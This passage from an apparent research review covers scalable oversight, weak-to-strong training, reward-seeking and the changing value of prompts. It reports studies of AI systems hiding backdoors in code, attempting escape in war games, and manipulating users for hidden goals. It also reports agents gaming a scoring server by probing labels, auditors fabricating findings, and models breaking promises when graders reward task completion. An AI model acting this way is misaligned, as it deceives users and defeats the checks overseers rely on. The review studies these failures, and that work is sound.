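### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test a judge against one or two models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had many language models play four games against one another, taking both roles:

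- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its normal tests, and another inspects the program for anything suspicious.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

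The researchers rated the players with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating. If it is rated 400 points lower, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), so it should win about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played as well as possible. A difference of 400 points in general rating can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller difference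 within a game.

The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how likely *nested oversight* is to succeed. In this setup, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give a 49% chance overall, so adding steps helps only if it makes each one much more likely to succeed. For each game, the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

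| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay about as persuasive |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escaping AIs stay about the same |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, whereas players who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows.

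These percentages shouldn't be read as the chance of keeping control of a real system. They come from extending straight lines fitted to game results, and the calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. But in a real chain, a model that deceived its overseer would then oversee the next model. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure which answers people like.

The games also leave out important features of real work. A model that describes a clever escape to a narrator may be unable to carry one out. The hidden faults were often obvious to people and were confined to one program, whereas a real attacker could spread one across many files. Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code because they produced working faults more often, but they were no better at hiding those faults.

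Recchia and colleagues raise another problem with the Debate results. The questions stayed equally hard as the judges improved, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In practice, people give stronger models harder questions. The results could therefore make oversight look more durable than it is.

All the deceptive players were following instructions to deceive. A model that learned to mislead people during training might behave differently. Wen and colleagues found a sign of this when they tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on their own model.

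### A second model that warns the user

A debate judge reads both sides of an argument, but someone asking an AI system for advice usually hears only one and may not know that the system has a reason to mislead them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model could protect people in this situation. This second model, the *warden*, reads the conversation and can send the user private warnings, but it can't block messages or see the other model's private reasoning.

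The researchers recruited 120 people to make four decisions each with an AI adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. Half of the people also had a warden, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. They decided which candidate to hire, what files a coding assistant could access, which business strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

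The adviser achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board presentation task. It fell by 19 points in the hiring task, but that drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people distrust good advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. If rejecting good advice does as much harm as following manipulative advice, these figures imply that the warden is worthwhile only when more than about 20% of advisers are manipulative. A company whose assistants are nearly always honest would need a warden with fewer false alarms, or would have to use it only for decisions where manipulation could do great harm. Some of the drop was harmless, though. In the file-access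 task, people often offered the assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the user in 14 kinds of decision. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. A weak warden therefore provided much of the benefit. But the simulated users were a poor guide to what real people did, so the small difference between weak and strong wardens may not hold for people.

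The participants in the human study had the information they needed to choose well, such as the candidates' profiles or each fund's fees and chances of a payoff. The warden protected their judgement from persuasion and didn't have to supply missing knowledge. The advisers were also ordinary models instructed to manipulate, not trained to get past a warden.

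## Training strong models on weaker supervision

The judges in those experiments gave verdicts on finished answers. In training, a verdict also changes the model, so one mistake can affect many later answers. A model may learn the task its supervisor intended and do it better than the supervisor. It may also learn to reproduce the supervisor's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Whether a strong model outperforms its weaker supervisor or copies the supervisor's mistakes depends partly on the kind of mistake. Suppose someone labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and 30% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, nothing in the reviews predicts them, and a model trained on enough examples can become much more than 70% accurate. But if the labeller takes every sarcastic review literally, the mistakes follow a rule, and a capable model can learn that rule too.

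### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. *Weak-to-strong training* means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor, to see how much of the stronger model's ability comes out. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
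2. They train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels.

They then calculate the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model is right 72% of the time after training on the small model's labels, and the comparison copy trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. PGR is then (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels, though it may still make mistakes.

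Burns and colleagues expected some recovery because a large model has already learned a great deal from text, including what a favourable review is. The labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction the supervisor wants. The results varied widely by task.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
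| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Training a series of models, each labelling examples for the next larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

The confidence reward let a student keep its own answer when that answer differed from the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in ability.

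The worst results were on predicting which answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF because reward models make the same prediction. The correct labels for this task were themselves human ratings, so even a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student had matched a model trained on people's preferences, not that it had learned to judge answers better than people.

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. When the gap in ability was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the examples. With unlimited examples, a student trained simply to match the labels should imitate the supervisor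 perfectly, with a PGR of zero. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging if the same holds for human supervisors.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may not carry over to humans supervising superhuman models. First, language models learn from human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person would be wrong. The large models in the experiment had no similar practice at predicting small models. Second, the large models had already seen human-level work on many of the test topics, whereas a future model will have no superhuman work to learn from in its training text. In a partial test of the second concern, an old image classifier supervised a newer vision model that had never seen category labels, and the newer model still did much better than its supervisor.

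Models may also learn human mistakes more easily than random ones, because human mistakes can follow a pattern. In the earlier RLHF experiment, hurried readers tended to accept convincing fabrications, and the model learned to exploit this.

### Better methods, found by AI agents

Later theory supports part of this picture. The error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. The paper also proves that, for tasks with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

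In 2026, AI agents doing the research achieved a much higher recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem at Anthropic. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

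One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how little a weak supervisor may need to contribute. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, without using labels. The pattern alone doesn't show which side is better, so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. For that choice, the labels need only be right more often than wrong. The student then trains mostly on examples where label and pattern agree. Finally, the method adjusts the student to give confident verdicts that don't change when the two answers swap places.

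But the agents had help that a supervisor of superhuman work would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned the PGR. No student trained on those answers, but the agents used them to choose among methods. They also cheated by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the right label. On programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

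The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on the mathematics but not the programming. When the team adapted one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect the gain was small because they extracted the model's own preferences badly, not because the method can't work at that scale.

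In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately chose problems where results could be scored. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and tested the methods on public benchmarks, so nobody had to judge each proposal. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve the results. Agents that can outdo researchers on such problems still need someone to supply a sound test, and weak-to-strong training matters most where nobody has one.

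### Learning without human examples

Some researchers see human judgement as a limit that models should exceed. Their best-known evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built to play Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict human players' moves. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules, began with random moves, and played against itself. In each position it searched through possible continuations, then trained its neural network to predict the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger.

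After three days of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, whose training had started from human games. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

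In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton object to training agents on ratings that people give before seeing what an action leads to, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, using measurements such as exam results or a user's heart rate. A person's report can also count as a consequence, such as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it tasted good.

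### Where the reward comes from when there is no score

The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can apply them to millions of games. Few other tasks have such rules. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could choose measurements that suit a user's goal and combine them into a reward, and that the user's feedback could correct the choice. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

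This proposal still relies on human judgement, but moves it to checking whether a measure reflects the user's goal. For example, an agent could raise the step count of a user who should be resting a stress fracture, and the user would have to notice that steps no longer indicated fitness. The user can notice this without knowing how to design a training programme, so their feedback can still help an agent that knows far more about exercise. This feedback is much less useful for a thirty-year energy plan, because the consequences arrive too late to train on.

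A model can also be trained on its own ratings, but these don't teach it what people want. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and trained it on those ratings. The 60 training runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one type professed loyalty to "the Party", and others wrote strings of hyphenated words or said their answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a larger model might behave differently. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples, but the rules of Go gave every training run the same goal.

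Another option is to use a model as the judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour, a task with no natural score. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for its verdicts on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to assert conclusions it had not established.

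Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, which kept false alarms low. After this training, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much more capable Opus 4.6. A fallible judge can thus give a useful training signal if the question is made easier, and people can improve that signal by planting cases whose answers they know.

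### What training against a grader does to a model

The *grader* is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model, a set of software tests or a person. A model that does well in training may be trying to do the task, or it may be working out what the grader will score highly and producing that. Researchers call the second tendency *reward-seeking*.

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result, decides the grader would notice, and does honest work instead. Its behaviour is fine as long as it expects the grader to notice.

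Because the two kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards the right thing, ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to do so. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If the model follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, it is seeking reward:

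Grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The researchers applied this test to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between users and the company's leadership instead.

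*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports the results of a later experiment that replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
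|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Someone who tested it only under those conditions would conclude that training had made it more honest in general.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or company leaders, and on short programming tasks the test identified the right target each time. But this check can't rule out that some detail of the invented documents favoured one side, and the measurements apply only to the coding tasks tested. The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 did not find it.

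A selection argument explains why reward-seeking might spread. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share of attempts with thoughts about the grader grows by

change in share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward = 0.009 / 0.51

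or about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. After 20 rounds the share is about 81%. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models, and in its simulation traits that correlated with reward became more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure these pressures, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about why traits spread. Those arguments have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model gets 1,000 rounds of training spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment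 is reinforced in ten rounds, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

A fallible rater can still train a model to be more honest if the rater's mistakes are random. If a rater judges both honest and dishonest reports correctly 80% of the time, honest reports are approved four times as often as dishonest ones. Training then makes honest reports more common, though more slowly than with a perfect rater. But if the rater always approves reports that contain convincing fabrications, those reports are approved more often than honest ones, and training favours them. Adding raters reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all believe the same fabrications.

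Højmark and colleagues' results make the second kind of mistake more worrying. Burns and colleagues could hope that a strong student would not copy its supervisor's errors because it understood the task better. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards will look for those errors, and a more capable model should be better at finding them.

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that penalties for bad behaviour have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 points whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It succeeds 60% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% if it breaks it. Breaking the rule then gives a higher average score if the monitor catches fewer than 15% of violations. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but further training can teach the agent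 to avoid detection. Baum therefore thinks better monitors help but don't solve the problem.

There is also evidence that the effects of training on good behaviour can extend well beyond the cases people judged. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits it considered beneficial, improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to fields outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are consistent with models learning the intention behind a limited set of judgements. However, a reward-seeking model could produce the same scores by recognising what each benchmark rewards. Comparing copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader would help distinguish between these explanations.

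## How the value of instructions changes with capability

Training determines much of how a model behaves, but users still have to tell it what to do. If the earlier argument about instructions is right, instructions on how to do a task should become less valuable as models improve, while instructions on what to achieve should keep their value.

*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) measures a prompt's value by how much it helps a model produce something, compared with what the same model could have produced without it. By this measure, a hint that was decisive for one model can be worthless for its successor.

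### Asking a model to think step by step

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the user tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often with just the words "Think step by step." A model asked for 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to do this without being asked.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked eight models each question 25 times per prompt, including one prompt to think step by step and another to answer directly without explanation.

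Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7% for Sonnet 3.5. Reasoning models gained much less, with increases of 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and Gemini Flash 2.5 became 3.3% less accurate. The prompt also made reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer to respond, adding about 10 to 20 seconds.

Even the larger gains overstate what the instruction adds in ordinary use, because the researchers told models in the comparison condition not to explain their thinking. Without either instruction, many models wrote out some reasoning. Asking for reasoning could also make models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

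Step-by-step reasoning hasn't become less useful. Models now do it by default, so users gain little by asking for it.

Another popular technique is to give the model a role, such as a world-class physicist. The same group tested this in December 2025 on six models, using nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and about 300 similarly hard ones from another. Knowledge at Wharton reports that expert roles didn't make the models consistently more accurate, even when the role matched the subject. Giving the models the role of a toddler made four of the six less accurate. Some models declined to answer questions outside their assigned speciality, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

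Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says people assumed roles would really help when language models first came out, but that roles matter less today. The experiment supports only the claim about today's models, since an early assumption doesn't show that roles once worked. Roles still change an answer's tone and presentation, so they can help users describe the result they want.

### Rules that help one model and hinder another

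Instructions about method can also do harm. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Imran Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on school-level mathematics problems. The first contained only the question, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and required it to show its arithmetic, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and ignore outside common sense.

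| Model, as labelled in the study | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

One problem shows how the rules could help GPT-4o. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She has invited 16 friends and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o worked out that 12 guests would come and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine bags costing $18. With the rules, it followed the wording of the problem and answered $24.

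The newer model sometimes followed the same rules too literally. In one problem, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with a further 10% off the sale price. The model answered $27 with the step-by-step prompt. With the rules, it calculated the sale price as $30 but refused to take off the last 10%, because the problem hadn't stated the sale price as a number.

Khan calls this reversal the "prompting inversion", but the evidence for it is weak. He ran each prompt once per problem, so the four-point advantage on GPT-4o could easily be chance. The benchmark is also easy for the newer model, which scored 97% on the smaller set without instructions. That model's label, gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, is dated about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested.

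Some of the examples are also faulty. Khan credits the rules with finding that 18 comes next in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The gaps between the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17. GPT-4o gave that answer with the step-by-step prompt. The rule stated in the problem gives 18 but doesn't fit the earlier numbers.

On the full benchmark, prompts with the rules did no worse than the question alone, and the best prompt still included an instruction about method. If the results are right, they show that one set of rules stopped helping, not that stronger models do best without any advice on method.

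*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing older and newer models from three families on writing 195 Python functions. Every prompt was run three times. The table shows how many more functions each model got right, on average, with an engineered prompt than with a plain request.

| Model | Two worked examples | Step by step | Examples of right and wrong reasoning |
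|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

The table doesn't show a general decline in the value of instructions. Worked examples helped GPT-4o less than they helped its predecessor, but they helped Qwen2.5 after hindering Qwen2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning clearly helped only Mistral 7B. Small differences in the table mean little, because the number of functions a model got right with the same plain request varied by up to six between runs.

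The worked examples in this experiment were pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so they also showed what the function was supposed to do. That may be why they kept more of their value than a bare request to reason did. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment can't show whether the same is true of newer models.

### Written procedures for specialised work

The best evidence that method instructions still matter comes from agents doing specialised work. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one kind of task that an agent can open when needed. It sometimes includes scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-curated skills on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours, and used programs to check the results.

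Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains didn't shrink steadily as models became more capable. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate without skills and still gained 15.8 or 19.7 points, depending on the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest pass rate without skills and gained only 4.1 points.

These averages probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills can also include working code, so instructions alone may not account for the whole gain. Even so, a strong model clearly doesn't use the best method for every job without help.

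Skills helped most in natural science, where pass rates rose by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics and operations research, where they rose by 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains vary because models have seen fewer specialised procedures from some fields in training. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, since agents without skills did worst in finance and economics, but skills added only 14.2 points there.

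A procedure can also contain information that is newer than the model's training. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill with an instruction for agents to replace an old command for the Hugging Face model library with a new one. A very capable programmer who hadn't heard of the change would need the same instruction. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills.

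Even a model that knows a procedure may not follow it every time, so written steps can still help it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes rewriting a skill for a weaker agent to spell out steps that a stronger agent would usually take unprompted. The rewritten versions also helped the stronger agent, raising its pass rate on spreadsheet tasks from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3%.

But a model has to be able to carry out the procedure. *Skill-Use* (2026) compared 779 runs in which an agent opened a skill to runs on the same tasks without one. Agents that followed the skill closely did better than they had without it, while those that followed it partially or incorrectly did worse. An agent may commit to the tools a procedure prescribes and then fail to finish the task with them. This could explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained so little, and why examples hindered Qwen2. A method instruction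 may help most when a model can follow it but can't yet do the task well without it.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results closer to the expected decline in the value of instructions as models become more capable. On one group of tasks, written instructions called skills raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, by 14.2 points and that of GPT 5.4 by 3.1. Skills written by language models often worked better than those written by people.

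Whether people still need to write these procedures depends on how a model produces them. In the SkillsBench experiment, three agents wrote their own skills before starting work and then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. Some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence, and in other cases the agent never found the skills it had written. *Skill∞* (2026) used an automated process to improve skills repeatedly. Its pass rate on SkillsBench was 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills curated by people and 45.5% without skills. Strong agents can therefore still need written procedures even when they no longer need a person to write them.

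General background helps less than a specialised procedure. Many software projects contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, with standing instructions for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and files generated by the agents lowered it by 2%, but both differences could be chance. The agent-generated files also increased costs by 23%.

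The agents followed the instructions, so the result can't be explained by agents ignoring them. The instructions led them to explore and test more, which costs money. Overviews of the project didn't help. The researchers recommend limiting instructions to requirements that an agent couldn't find in the project's ordinary documentation, such as an unusual coding convention.

### What developers have taken out of their prompts

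AI companies have shortened their prompts as their models have improved. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding tests.

One change concerned code comments, the notes programmers leave for other readers. The old prompt told the model to "default to writing no comments" and limited any comment to one short line. Anthropic added this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, though it knew complicated code sometimes needs a longer explanation. The new prompt instructs the model to "write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match the existing comments, names and style. This is closer to a goal instruction because it describes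 the result and lets the model decide how many comments the code needs.

Anthropic moved some of the old text, its instructions for testing and reviewing code, into separate skills that the agent opens when needed. The tests therefore don't show that the model could do without everything the company removed. They also measured coding performance, so they could miss the effect of a rule about comments, which might matter to human readers without affecting whether the code works.

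Weaker models still receive longer prompts. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article based on captured prompts, Claude Code's prompt for the strong model Opus 4.8 fell from 2,686 words to 830 with its memory feature on. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rule against comments. If Anthropic had just found a better way to write prompts, it would have had reason to shorten them all.

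OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter standing prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal coding tests, while reducing tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. OpenAI warns that results will vary and tells developers to test each change on their own work. It advises removing repeated instructions, unnecessary examples and irrelevant tools, so some of the gain may come from tidier prompts rather than from letting the model choose its method.

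The company tells developers to keep background information about the field, firm limits, rules on when to ask for approval, and criteria for success. It also recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault. Its earlier *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the outcome and letting the model find an efficient way to reach it.

Later guidance calls for clear, consistent prompts, not just shorter ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at following long instructions, but more sensitive to unclear or conflicting ones. A forgotten line in a skill can make the model stop and ask for permission. OpenAI strongly recommends checking every instruction file the model can read and telling it which instructions take priority.

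Bad instructions can do more harm when a model follows them more closely. Suppose an agent has an old file with instructions to edit a customer list by hand, although the company now has a program for the job. An obedient agent might spend hours on manual edits when a less obedient one would have used the program. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the new model's work worse.

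The same guide recommends one method instruction that remains very useful. Before reporting progress on a long task, the model should check each claim against the results its tools returned. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The model was already able to do this check but often skipped it without the instruction.

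OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also gives both kinds of instruction. For unsupervised work, it tells developers to specify the outcome and the decisions that need the user's input. For coding, it still suggests rules such as reusing existing code and adding tests only for a particular purpose. Some of these rules reflect what the code's owners want to maintain, not gaps in the model's knowledge. All this guidance comes from companies describing their own products, mostly without publishing the underlying tests, but it shows which instructions they think are worth giving a strong model.

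### Why better models can make goals more valuable

A formula illustrates why instructions about goals and instructions about methods can change in value in opposite directions. If r is the chance that the model understands what the user wants, and a is the chance that it then does the work well, the chance of a satisfactory result is r × a.

A goal instruction that removes all doubt about the request raises r to 1, so it adds (1 − r) × a. A method instruction that prevents a share m of the model's mistakes adds r × m × (1 − a). As the model gets better at the work, a rises, which makes the goal instruction more valuable and the method instruction less valuable.

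Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan without giving a budget or saying whether they prefer cities or beaches. If there are four equally likely combinations of budget and destination and the model picks one at random, r is 0.25. The table compares a full statement of the user's wishes with a method instruction that prevents half of the model's mistakes.

| Model | No added instruction | Goal stated | Method stated |
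|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work well 60% of the time | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Does the work well 95% of the time | 24% | 95% | 24% |
| Also guesses the user's wishes 80% of the time | 76% | 95% | 78% |

With the better model, stating the goal adds 71 points instead of 45, and the method instruction adds less than one point. The last row shows an exception: the user gains much less by stating information the model can find itself, such as a budget and preferences in old emails.

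OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is better at working out a user's underlying goal from context, and Anthropic reports that Claude now saves relevant memories automatically. Better models may therefore also make some instructions about goals unnecessary. It is most useful to state goals that the model can't find anywhere or that the user has only just decided on. Limits also remain useful when a wrong guess would cause harm, since a user who says "don't book anything yet" doesn't have to rely on the model to infer it.

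The formula also accounts for the large gains in SkillsBench. The value of a method instruction depends on how well the model already does that particular task. GPT-5.5 failed about half of the SkillsBench tasks without skills, so there were many mistakes that written procedures could prevent. On school mathematics, where a model already answers 97% of questions correctly, even a perfect method could add only 3 points.

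### Requests that leave something out

If goals and context matter, people should get worse results when they leave them out. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on short requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" and "Generate code for user input." In a second version, the user added a role or rules, the purpose of the work and the form of answer they wanted. In a third, the model asked one to three questions before answering.

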